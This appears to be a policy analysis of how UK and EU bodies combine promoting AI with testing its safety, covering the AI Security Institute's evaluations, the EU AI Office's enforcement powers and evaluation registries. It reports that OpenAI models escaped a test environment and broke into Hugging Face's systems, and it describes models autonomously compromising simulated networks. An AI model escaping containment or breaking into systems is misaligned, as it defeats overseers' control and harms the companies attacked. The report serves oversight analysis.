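In 2023 the same government's innovation agency, Innovate UK, started BridgeAI, a programme to help businesses in farming, construction, transport and the creative industries adopt AI. BridgeAI's partners include the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI research, and the British Standards Institution (BSI), the national standards body.

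| | AI Security Institute | BridgeAI |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | £66 million a year | £100 million in total |
| Stated problem | Governments need to understand the risks of advanced AI | Sectors that could benefit from AI are slow to adopt it |
| Basis for selection | Estimated risk that a model has harmful abilities, and how many people could use it | Expected gains in productivity, and the quality of the business proposal |
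| Examples | A test of bias in career advice; simulated attacks on company networks | V-Lab's AI training for construction workers; Hack Partners' system for monitoring railways |

The two BridgeAI examples were among 98 projects that shared £32 million in August 2024. Innovate UK's standard application form covers the market, the team, value for money and the risks to the project. A danger to the public would count mainly as a risk to the project's success, as in the NHS AI Lab's competition.

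In BridgeAI, BSI helps firms understand and use AI standards. This can make products safer, since a firm that follows a good standard will keep better records and test more carefully, but such guidance does not replace testing a particular product. BSI also sells standards and certification, so it benefits if more firms adopt AI and want to prove that they have done it properly.

The government has separated promotion from testing here, but neither the institute nor BridgeAI is likely to test the ordinary products that BridgeAI funds. If a railway monitoring system failed to detect a damaged track, the institute would probably never examine the system, because it concentrates on the most advanced models. BridgeAI's assessors review proposals before the finished systems exist. The railway company and the safety regulator would have to find the fault.

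### What the institute pays others to study

The institute also funds research closer to everyday uses of AI. In October 2024 it opened its Systemic Safety Grants, with £4 million for a first round of about 20 projects at up to £200,000 each. It asked researchers to study the systems around AI models, including what could go wrong as health care, energy or financial services come to depend on AI, and how society could limit the damage from deepfakes.

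Innovate UK, the agency behind BridgeAI, also helped to run these grants for research on harm. Kyle introduced the grants by saying that he wanted to speed up AI adoption and that this depended on public trust. Although his reason for funding safety research was to promote adoption, the questions put to applicants were about failures and how to prevent them. NIST, by contrast, used its roundtables to ask what was stopping people from buying AI.

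A second scheme, the Alignment Project, pays for research on how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. It began in July 2025 with £15 million and invited proposals from fields including game theory, cognitive science and the theory of computation. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million and had supported its first 60 projects, in eight countries.

Some of that money comes from companies whose models the institute tests. Anthropic was an early backer, and OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. The companies are funding basic research, so the conflict of interest is milder than if they paid for evaluations of their own models. Their funding still gives the institute another reason to stay on good terms with them.

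Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) raise a different concern about grants in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, a commentary on the institute's future. They argue that the institute should avoid becoming a research funder because its technical staff are its most valuable asset and could easily be overstretched. Reviewing proposals does take time from testing, but a grant can also pay for work the institute has no staff to do.

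### Naming the models

The institute's first published results were of little use to anyone choosing a model. In May 2024 it reported on five models from major laboratories but identified them only as red, purple, green, blue and yellow, according to Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024). Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* reported that the institute had declined to say publicly which companies' models it had tested. The results showed that some leading models had weak safeguards, but no company had to answer for them because none was named.

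That changed within six months, when the institute and its American counterpart published a joint report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The American centre has published no separate report on a US company's model since 2024, while the British institute published at least two in 2026. In April it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network.

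On 1 December 2026 the AI Security Institute published results from a much harder simulation in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. The simulated network had stronger security, and its designers had not deliberately left any route open. Both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run without human help. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time.

The institute tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the results show what the models can do rather than what an ordinary customer could get them to do. It also disclosed that the network had no active defenders and that a setup error had given the models extra starting access. Publishing these details counts in the institute's favour, because they made the result less dramatic.

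Still, this result was fairly easy for OpenAI to accept, because it showed that the company's models were extremely capable and supported the "Critical" cyber rating OpenAI had already given them. A finding that the public versions had poor safeguards would have been harder to accept. The institute has published a finding of that kind at least once, in the Claude 3.5 Sonnet report.

The institute also names Chinese models. It found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

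### What stays private

In its 2024 policy, the institute said it would publish only "a select portion" of its results. It withholds material that is commercially confidential, sensitive or related to national security. It also keeps details of its methods private, because a developer who knew exactly how a test worked could train a model to pass it.

These are sound reasons for withholding some information, and the private results reach people who can act on them. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes the findings as part of its daily dealings with AI companies, security agencies and other governments. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. Developers could presumably fix many of these before criminals found them.

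But the label "commercially confidential" could protect a trade secret or hide an embarrassing fault, and an outsider who sees only the selected results can't tell which. The institute does at least make clear in its policy that no test is a comprehensive assessment and that it does not aim to declare any system "safe", so a company should not be able to present a good result as government approval.

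MPs could check some of this on the public's behalf, but they have had trouble getting a meeting. In September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that its July request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. This may have been just poor administration while the government was moving the institute between departments.

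A letter in November showed that the institute could get a warning out quickly. The institute's directors wrote to the prime minister on 29 November (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*), and Downing Street published the letter the next day (AI Security Institute, 2026). The Danish journalist Fischer-Nielsen (2026), in *De ved mest om AI-sikkerhed i verden*, called it ominous and reported that a new advance had sped up AI development, with a risk that the people behind it would lose control. Burnham's government wants more AI, but he released the alarming letter promptly, which the Atomic Energy Commission did not do with its accident study.

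### Seventeen days without new models

The institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, so it relies on voluntary testing. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, questioned this reliance in 2024, and the weakness became obvious in September 2026.

That month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until US agencies had tested them. A senior American official told Politico that the US wanted to secure its own systems first (Stan 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model. It was the second time in a month that the company had declined to submit a model (Kelly 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

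The Trump administration reversed its request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cited an article in the Telegraph. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. That is short for a government dispute, but a company may finish and launch a model before diplomats restore access, leaving no chance to test it before release.

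Voluntary access limits the institute's independence. As this episode shows, a company or a foreign government can decide what the institute tests. Voluntary access may also affect what it publishes, because a tester that embarrasses a developer has reason to fear losing access to the next model. That effect would be hard to see from outside. The official explanation for the September request was unrelated to any published report, and OpenAI's cooperation on the December tests suggests that the institute has kept its access to that company despite reporting frankly on dangerous abilities.

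A law could remove both problems by requiring developers to submit their most powerful models for testing. MPs have asked the government whether voluntary commitments are still sufficient, in a letter that UK Parliament published after a security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A British law would be difficult to enforce against an American company that Washington had told not to comply, although Britain could bar the company from selling an untested model in the UK.

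### Whether an internal wall is enough

Several facts support the view that internal separation is enough. The institute has its own budget and directors, and no target for adoption. Many of its staff come from research laboratories and universities, and other researchers will judge them on the quality of their work. In Tirole's terms, they have one mission and a professional audience that cares about it. Being inside government also helps them get attention, because a director can write directly to the prime minister.

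Promoting AI has arguably also brought the institute more money. In October 2026 the government promised it an additional £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Ministers argued that Britain would get the economic benefits of AI only if its infrastructure, businesses and public services could withstand new threats. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) put security in the same package as help for British AI firms to grow. A safety agency with no connection to growth might have found it harder to get that much from the Treasury.

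The case against this arrangement is that ministers control the separation between promoting AI and testing its safety. Because the institute is a directorate of a department, they have been able to change its name, emphasis and home by announcement, and they can change its budget the same way. Having separate regulatory staff also did not protect the Atomic Energy Commission's accident study.

Suppose the Cabinet Office is about to give every civil servant an AI assistant, and the institute finds that the assistant can leak confidential files. The same department would be responsible for both the rollout and the testers. Even if nobody ordered a cover-up, officials could ask for another round of tests, or the institute's managers could decide to study a different model because they were worried about next year's budget.

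On the day Kyle renamed the institute, DSIT announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using AI in public services. Its July 2025 agreement with OpenAI covered both public services and closer cooperation with the institute. The department was therefore seeking to work with the same companies as suppliers and as subjects of its tests.

The record so far favours the defenders of internal separation, but only on the easier cases. Reports that AI models can attack company networks support the government's case for spending more on security and don't embarrass the officials who are bringing AI into public services. A report on a serious fault in a tool that the government itself was installing would be much stronger evidence that separation works, but the institute's reports on Mythos Preview and the OpenAI models don't describe such a fault.

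Ministers could also weaken the separation by giving the institute new work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri advise against putting it in charge of deploying AI in the public sector, which would make it judge its own rollouts. But they want it to help build Britain's AI assurance industry, which the government thinks could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. The institute would supply testing software and help set requirements for firms that sell evaluations. The conflict would be smaller because the institute would be promoting the checking of AI, not AI itself, but it might still be slower to criticise poor tests by the British firms it was supporting.

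## The European Commission's AI Office: funding, standards and enforcement together

The European Commission's AI Office can demand access to a company's models and fine the company if it refuses, whereas the UK AI Security Institute depends on companies agreeing to hand over their models. The Office also has to help spread AI through the European economy, so it both promotes and regulates the same technology, as the US Atomic Energy Commission once did.

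*Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) refers to a "twin objective" of promoting the uptake of AI and addressing its risks. One article requires the Office to develop ways of testing general-purpose models, which can do many tasks, and to investigate breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Another requires it to "support the accelerated development, roll-out and use of trustworthy AI systems". The Act also has both aims. Its first article, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lists both rules on enforcement and "measures to support innovation".

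The Office is part of the Commission's department for digital policy, not a separate agency, and follows that department's annual plan. It investigates and helps prepare decisions, but the Commission makes them. Under the 2024 decision, its operating money comes from the AI budget of the Digital Europe Programme, which also funds projects that promote AI adoption. Testing and promotion therefore compete for money even where they share expertise.

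### Six units and about 140 people

The European Commission's *European AI Office* page lists six units. The descriptions in the table are based partly on EUbusiness's account of how the Office first divided its work.

| Unit | Work | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety | Risks and testing of the most capable models | Assessment |
| Regulation and Compliance | Applying the AI Act and pursuing breaches | Enforcement |
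| Excellence in AI and Robotics | Funds research; coordinates GenAI4EU, which encourages industry to use generative AI | Promotion |
| AI Innovation and Policy Coordination | Encourages uptake through advice centres and "AI Factories"; supports regulatory sandboxes | Mostly promotion |
| AI for Societal Good | International projects such as weather modelling and cancer diagnosis | Promotion |
| AI in Health and Life Science | Uses of AI in medicine and biology, judging by its name | Probably promotion |

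Four of the six units mainly promote AI, but units differ in size. In a 2026 parliamentary reply reported by Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, the commissioner in charge, Henna Virkkunen, said that the Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the safety unit. That is almost 30 per cent before counting the enforcement lawyers in Regulation and Compliance. (The Commission's page says "more than 125" staff, which may be an older figure.)

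The Office has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), his work will include "innovation and adoption, as well as model testing and evaluation". Combining these duties is a practical way to share scarce expertise, but it means the same scientist advises on both how to test a model and how to spread its use.

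### What the Office can now demand

Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also deal with "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control. But the Commission could not investigate, order changes or impose fines until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

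The Commission can now require documents and information (Article 91 of the AI Act), evaluate a model and obtain access to it (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101), according to the Chinese press report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million. In extreme cases the Commission can also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", its spokesman Thomas Regnier said in a statement quoted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

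The Office also supervises AI systems, such as chatbots, when the same company makes both the system and the underlying model. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the AI Act, lets the Office's officials enter such a company's premises in the EU, copy its records and question its staff. The Office can reclaim its costs from companies that broke the rules, which gives it a small financial incentive to find faults that runs counter to its duty to promote AI.

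With these powers, the Office can get access to models without being friendly to industry, so the case for its promotional role has to rest mostly on shared expertise. Goodwill still has some value, because a company that cooperates will usually explain its model sooner than one that contests requests through its lawyers.

The Office used its new powers quickly, sending its first formal requests for information to model developers on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risks. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such developers, describes the Office's earlier approach as "very cooperative". Requests for information are only the first step, and they don't show what the Office will do when an answer is unsatisfactory.

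### Who a subsidised test is for

The EU also funds tests that companies request, through four Testing and Experimentation Facilities (TEFs). These are networks of sites, such as hospitals, farms and factories, where companies can try nearly finished AI products in realistic conditions. They cover health care, farming and food, manufacturing, and cities. The European Commission's *Testing and Experimentation Facilities* page lists a budget of €40 million to €60 million for each, and more than €220 million in total. The EU planned to provide €110 million, with €30 million for each of the first three and €20 million for cities, and member states were to pay roughly the other half.

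Small and medium-sized companies pay little or nothing to use the testing facilities. TEF-Health's *Concept of Testing and Experimentation Facilities*, which reproduces the Commission's answers to common questions, says that access is free for them under EU state aid rules, while larger companies pay according to a price list. In practice, the subsidy varies between calls. In *TEF Health Call 2026* (2026), France's Health Data Hub offered to design and carry out validation studies for small companies at a price "reduced to zero".

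In return for the money, the company gets a report. In one TEF-Health service, the French testing laboratory LNE spends about two months measuring how well an AI system performs on a set of test data. It also checks the quality of the data and, if the company needs it, how well the system copes with unusual conditions. The report is meant to help the company show that it meets the AI Act's accuracy requirements.

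This is real safety testing, and it probably catches faults that a small company could not afford to look for. In its answers, the Commission also suggests letting a product's future users help define the tests, since a nurse, for example, may think of a situation that the programmer has never seen.

But the facilities' customers are the companies whose AI they test. TEF-Health's *Unlocking Health-AI Market Access* (2026), a brochure for Belgian companies, advertises help in turning AI into "market-ready offerings". LNE describes the purpose more neutrally, as finding out whether AI systems can be trusted. Companies keep the intellectual property that results from the tests, and the Commission's page on the facilities mentions no public register of results. The facilities do not replace certification bodies, so a company can sell its product without a good result from a facility.

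Suppose a small company makes software that warns nurses about sepsis, and a publicly funded test shows that it misses one in five cases among patients over 80. The company could make patients safer by fixing the fault or by selling the software only for use with younger patients. It could also keep the report to itself, in which case hospitals would never see the finding.

A regulator might eventually see the report, because once the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, companies will have to keep technical documentation that lets authorities check compliance. But TEF-Health says its publicly funded project lasts five years from January 2023, and the Act's rules for AI in medical devices apply only from August 2028. The subsidised testing is therefore due to end months before those rules begin, although EU law on medical devices already covers many of the same products.

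For now, a subsidised test helps the customer directly, but it helps the regulator only if the company uses the result well. There is a sensible reason not to require companies to publish their results. Those with the weakest products have the most to learn from a test, and a duty to publish might keep them away.

The TEFs avoid one weakness of the NHS AI Lab, where a panel chose the most promising products, because they must give all technology companies in eligible countries open and non-discriminatory access. But they test only products whose makers ask for a test, and these may not be the riskiest ones. Applicants to run a TEF also had to explain how it would survive after EU funding ended, and a facility that depends on fees will have a reason to keep its customers happy.

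Under the omnibus, if a high-risk system supervised by the AI Office needs an outside assessment before sale, the developer pays the assessor, but the assessor works on the Commission's behalf. The Commission can take the work away immediately if the assessor does it badly, and the developer can't switch to a more lenient assessor.

### Sandboxes

In a regulatory sandbox, a company develops or tests an AI system for a limited time while a public authority supervises, following a plan both have agreed on. Every EU country must have access to at least one sandbox, either its own or one shared with other countries, by 2 August 2027, a year later than the Act originally required. The omnibus also allows the AI Office to run a sandbox for the systems it supervises.

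A sandbox serves the regulator better than a TEF does, because officials watch the tests themselves and can learn about a new kind of system before it goes on sale. The Act also lets them stop a test that reveals a serious risk nobody can reduce. But one official aim of sandboxes is "facilitating and accelerating access" to the EU market, and a company that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith is protected from fines under the Act. The authority writes a report at the end, which becomes public only if the authority and the company both agree.

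If the AI Office opens its own sandbox, it may spend months helping a company prepare a system and later have to investigate it. An official who approved the sandbox plan might be slow to admit that the plan had missed something. The Office could reduce this risk by assigning the investigation to staff who had no part in the sandbox.

### A target for uptake

The Commission launched its Apply AI Strategy in October 2025 to increase the use of AI, especially by smaller companies, and to make important European industries more competitive. In its outline of the strategy, the Commission sets no numerical targets for uptake or safety, but it promises an "AI Observatory" to follow trends and assess AI's effects on particular sectors. The Observatory's staff could choose to include harms in those assessments.

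The EU's best-known target comes from the Digital Decade, an older programme that the 2024 decision cites as a reason for creating the Office. The programme aims for at least 75 per cent of EU businesses to use cloud computing, big data or AI by 2030. The target is loose, since a company that only rents online storage can count towards it. Still, officials can report progress towards it every year, and they have no matching figure for faults found or accidents prevented. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict that officials shift some effort towards promoting adoption, the duty they can measure, though nothing in these documents shows that this has happened.

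The Commission's page on the AI Office also lists the omnibus among its "initiatives promoting the development and adoption of AI". The omnibus postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, mainly because technical standards were late.

### Standards that arrived too late

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and open to human oversight, among other things, but leaves most of the technical detail to standards. The Commission formally asks CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to write them. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts the standards, and national standards bodies comment and vote. If the Commission accepts a standard and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities assume the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless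 they can show otherwise.

These standards are formally voluntary, like NIST's, but have much more legal force. For some products, a manufacturer that applies the right standards can do the assessment itself instead of hiring an outside body. A weak standard could therefore allow a product to reach the market with little checking.

The members of JTC 21 are experts sent by national standards bodies from companies, consultancies, universities and public bodies. Their employers usually pay for their time, so a large technology company can spare an engineer for years of meetings more easily than a patients' group can. The standards would be worse without company experts, because companies know how their systems work, but these experts also have an interest in rules that are cheap to follow.

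The Commission first requested the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The EU did not adopt the Act until June 2024, so the committee started work before the law was final and then had about ten months to finish. This probably explains part of the delay, as does the time it takes so many countries to agree. In the omnibus, Parliament and the Council also mention delays to the technical specifications and guidance that could have served as alternatives to the standards, and to the appointment of national authorities. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission about their contact points for enforcement.

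The Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the proposal made the new start date depend on when the standards were ready, with December 2027 as the latest date for the first group of systems. Parliament and the Council replaced this condition with fixed dates. The resulting law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), six days before the original deadline for many high-risk systems.

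| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's powers over general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images without consent or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
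| High-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Fixed dates remove an incentive to hold up the standards. Under the Commission's proposal, late standards would have delayed the rules, so companies with experts on the committee could have gained from slowing its work. However, the first group of systems now gets the longest delay the Commission had proposed, even if the standards are ready early.

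There is a fair case for waiting. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the aim was to give companies standards and guidance before they have to comply. Without them, a careful company might spend heavily on tests that the final standard does not recognise, and careless companies could claim that nobody had told them what to do.

The delay disadvantages people outside the industry. The high-risk rules, which now start 16 months later, cover systems such as a biased one for judging loan applications, which neither the NIST centre nor the UK institute is likely to test. The delay may also have effects after December 2027, because systems already on the market by then are exempt from the new requirements until their design changes significantly. A company that first sells its loan software to a private bank in November 2027 can keep selling the same version to other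 private banks.

The Commission, which runs the AI Office, proposed the delay, and Parliament and the Council approved it, so the Office was following its instructions when it accepted the change. The Commission's own staff would have to help enforce the postponed rules, and one reason for the delay was that preparations for which the Commission shared responsibility were behind schedule.

### Trust and its critics

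The Commission argues that enforcement and promotion help each other. When the new powers took effect, Virkkunen called enforcement a step towards "AI that people and businesses can understand and trust" (quoted in McNeil, 2026, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*). She later argued that innovation depends on the trust that good regulation builds, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI.

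Like NIST's version of the trust argument, this argument doesn't justify giving one body both duties. The Commission's better argument is the single market. A company that wants to sell in 27 countries would rather follow one set of rules than 27, and a regulator that does its job well helps the industry by enforcing those rules consistently.

Critics think the Commission gives too much weight to competitiveness. The New York Times, as summarised by Uuk, found that worries about competitiveness and shortages of staff and money had slowed the Act's implementation. Parliament and the Council say in the omnibus that the changes do not reduce the level of protection. That is largely true of the requirements they postponed, but those requirements provide no protection until they apply.

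The Office's size is a more concrete problem. Just before the new powers took effect, Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit that would use them. Lawfare reports that Pour Demain, a think tank, wants at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission responds that it is hiring, and McNeil reports that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. That would bring the total to about 74, less than half of Pour Demain's figure. But in late September the New York Times still counted only about 40 people in the safety unit, so the recruits may not have arrived or may work in other units. The omnibus promises the Office "adequate resources" but names no sum and leaves funding to the EU's normal budget process.

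Members of the European Parliament have criticised how the Office responded after OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company's blog post and called on the Office to use its powers more actively. Axel Voss, a German conservative, said enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted.

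In the Commission's defence, its powers had not yet started when the models escaped. The Act also generally exempts testing before a model's release, so it is unclear whether the Office could have punished the company even a month later. In September Regnier told developers to "get their house in order" and said that the Act was now "fully enforced". That was a strong claim, since the first requests for information had gone out less than three weeks earlier.

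None of these complaints shows that the Office treated a company leniently because it also promotes AI. Most concern its size, its speed and gaps in the law, and a separate regulator with 40 safety staff would have the same problems. Many of the most advanced models also come from American and Chinese companies, so acting against them does little direct damage to European developers, although it may anger the US government. A harder test of the dual mandate will come when a European company that another part of the Office has spent years supporting produces a model with a serious fault.

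## Rules that protect safety findings inside a promoting programme

The European Commission could make awkward safety findings harder to suppress without taking promotion away from its AI Office. It could commit to a question before anyone knows the answer, list every study it starts, let its testers report directly to legislators, or withhold money until results arrive. Governments and research funders have tried all four safeguards, mostly outside AI, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

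### Naming the outcome in advance

A medical trial usually measures many things, such as deaths, heart attacks and blood pressure. Researchers who choose the main outcome after seeing the data can pick one that improved. Suppose a trial of a useless drug measures ten unrelated outcomes, each with a 1 in 40 chance of looking better by luck. The chance that at least one looks better is 1 − (39/40)¹⁰, or about 22 per cent. Advance registration prevents this by requiring researchers to name the main outcome publicly before they see the data.

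*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 per cent) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 published later (8 per cent). All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, had been registered before publication.

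Kaplan and Irvin considered other explanations for the fall. The later trials did not face tougher comparisons, since 64 per cent of them used a placebo, compared with 60 per cent of the earlier ones. Drug companies had contributed money or medicines to 23 of the 25 later trials, which should have pushed the results towards showing a benefit. Better-run trials should also have detected real benefits more often. A shortage of good new drugs is harder to rule out, because approvals of new heart drugs had been falling since about 1998. Large trials also often fail to show a benefit. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, a review of 120 very large trials, found that only 33 showed a significant benefit on the main outcome.

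The best evidence for registration is that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a heart-related outcome other than their main one. If those teams had been free to present that outcome as the main one, 12 to 14 of the trials (48 to 56 per cent) could have reported success, almost the same share as before 2000. The range depends on whether the two trials that succeeded on their main outcome are among the 12.

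Still, this comparison can't separate the effect of registration from the effects of other changes around 2000. Also, 18 of the 25 later trials had started before that year, so many of them probably registered partway through.

A second test comes from psychology, where some papers are registered reports. For these, a journal reviews the plan before the researchers collect any data, and normally agrees to publish whatever they find. *Preregistration in practice* reports that Scheel and colleagues (2021) found positive results in 44 per cent of registered reports and 96 per cent of ordinary papers. Two similar comparisons, which also counted studies with a registered plan but no promise of publication, found smaller gaps of 64 against 79 per cent and 48 against 66 per cent. The promise to publish may therefore matter more than the plan, although one of these two comparisons found similar effect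 sizes with and without the promise. Researchers also choose whether to use registered reports, and may do so for ideas they already doubt, so bias in ordinary papers may not explain the whole gap.

Committing in advance does not seem to make research duller. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers rated 29 registered reports as more rigorous than 57 ordinary papers and no less novel.

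For an AI programme, registration mainly protects the reporting of results. The LungIMPACT researchers had registered their outcomes, so they could not present quicker radiology reports as the trial's main result. Registration takes little time, because a competent team has to choose its outcomes anyway. A full registered report is slower, since work can't start until the reviewers agree, and an AI developer may have replaced the model by then. A testing body could avoid that delay by having reviewers approve one method for every new model.

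But registration does little to prevent bias in framing or project selection. A programme promoting AI note-taking could register only the minutes saved per consultation, then report that result accurately without having tested whether the tool is safe. It could also register a good question and not publish the results.

### A public list of evaluations

Unpublished studies have distorted the evidence on some medicines. *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* cites a finding that researchers published 98 per cent of antidepressant trials with positive results but only 48 per cent of those with negative results. At those rates, if 50 of 100 trials were positive, readers would see 49 positive results and 24 negative ones, an apparent success rate of 67 per cent.

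The UK government records evaluations of its own programmes in the Evaluation Registry. MPs on the Public Accounts Committee recommended a public tracker in 2022. Departments have had to use the Registry since April 2024, but a lack of resources delayed the public version, according to *Public site for government evaluations delayed due to resourcing issues* (Markson, 2024). The public version opened in March 2025.

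The Evaluation Task Force, a joint unit of the Treasury and the Cabinet Office, sets out the rules in its *Guidance on using the Evaluation Registry*. A department must register each evaluation by the time data collection starts, and it should publish the plan and the findings by default. If a department repeatedly fails to register evaluations, the Task Force reports it to the statistics regulator and to the Treasury officials who oversee its spending.

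Even when a department withholds a report, outsiders can see from the list that it exists, which was Milgrom's condition for drawing any conclusion from silence. In the earlier example of ten hospital tests and six good reports, a reader who sees that four reports are missing may assume the worst and lower the estimate from 88 to 58 per cent. If so, the programme gains nothing by hiding them.

It is hard to say how well departments comply, because the government counts entries but doesn't estimate how many there should be. The statistics regulator's post, the OSR's *Welcoming the new Evaluation Registry*, gives a total of more than 1,750 entries in June 2025, and the Evaluation Task Force has since reported more than 2,000. According to a minister's written answer, by January 2025 departments had told the Task Force of only one evaluation they had left out under an exemption (Twycross (2025),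 in *Government Departments*). Departments may rarely leave evaluations out, or they may rarely report doing so.

The closest figure to a compliance rate covers only the government's largest projects. According to the Evaluation Task Force's *Progress report on the Government Major Projects Evaluation Review Action Plan* (2026), only 34 per cent of these projects had good evaluation plans at the last review, and those without would cost £456 billion in total. This is real progress from 8 per cent in 2019, but the figure measures the quality of plans, not whether anyone published the results.

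### What departments published about Copilot

The government's trials of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office software, are a small test of whether departments publish disappointing results about AI. The Department for Business and Trade gave 1,000 staff access in late 2024. According to Civil Service World's *Copilot* (2025), the department's evaluators found small time savings on most tasks, but some tasks took longer, and they found no evidence that the savings had improved productivity. To its credit, the department published these findings while the government was pressing for more use of AI.

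In *Understanding the evaluation's role in measuring the impact of AI interventions* (2025), the Department for Business and Trade promised to weigh the benefits of Microsoft 365 Copilot against its costs, its environmental impact and the "risks to the Department". But its *Microsoft 365 Copilot evaluation* concludes that value for money and environmental impact need further evaluation. There may be a good reason the evaluation did less than planned, such as a lack of data, but outsiders can ask about it only because the plan was public.

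Other bodies also published their trials. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) covers 20,000 government employees, but the service collected the data itself and ran the trial as part of a drive to increase adoption. The Department for Work and Pensions used its own staff as evaluators, with advice from the Task Force and an outside professor (Lynch and Page, *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial*).

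Three published trials don't show how many others stayed private. In *Use of AI in Government* (March 2025), the Public Accounts Committee complained that the government had no systematic way of gathering lessons from AI pilots, although 70 per cent of the public bodies in an earlier survey were running or planning them. It also found that public bodies had published only 33 records on a separate register of algorithms that help make decisions about the public. Clark (2025) reported in *Public Sector* that there were more than 70 by July 2025, but again nobody gave the number of algorithms in use.

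The Task Force has since made AI evaluation a priority. Its strategy measures success in this area by surveying officials' awareness of good practice, but a count of AI evaluations started and published would be more useful.

### Ways around the list

The Registry protects reporting and takes very little time, since a department only has to fill in an entry for a study it has already planned. But departments can avoid it in several ways.

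A department does not have to register or publish an evaluation that would be exempt under freedom of information law, so there may be no public record that the evaluation took place. The exemptions include commercial interests, the formulation of policy and, since December 2024, "prejudice to the effective conduct of public affairs". Some of these are reasonable, but an official who wanted to hide a bad result about a supplier's AI tool could probably claim that one of them applied.

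A department can also avoid the rules by leaving an evaluation to an agency or arm's-length body, because the rules bind such bodies only when the evaluation concerns a major project. The NHS AI Lab was a major project, so the rules should cover any of its 13 product evaluations that were still running in April 2024. A smaller NHS scheme might not be covered. The rules apply to evaluations of government policies and programmes, so they probably do not cover the UK AI Security Institute's tests of companies' models.

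The government could close part of this gap by listing exempt evaluations without publishing their contents. It already does something similar for sensitive major projects, which should normally have a basic entry even when the details are secret. NIST's AI centre could likewise publish a numbered list of its confidential tests, with dates and subjects, and add each model's name after the model is released.

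### The Pentagon's test office

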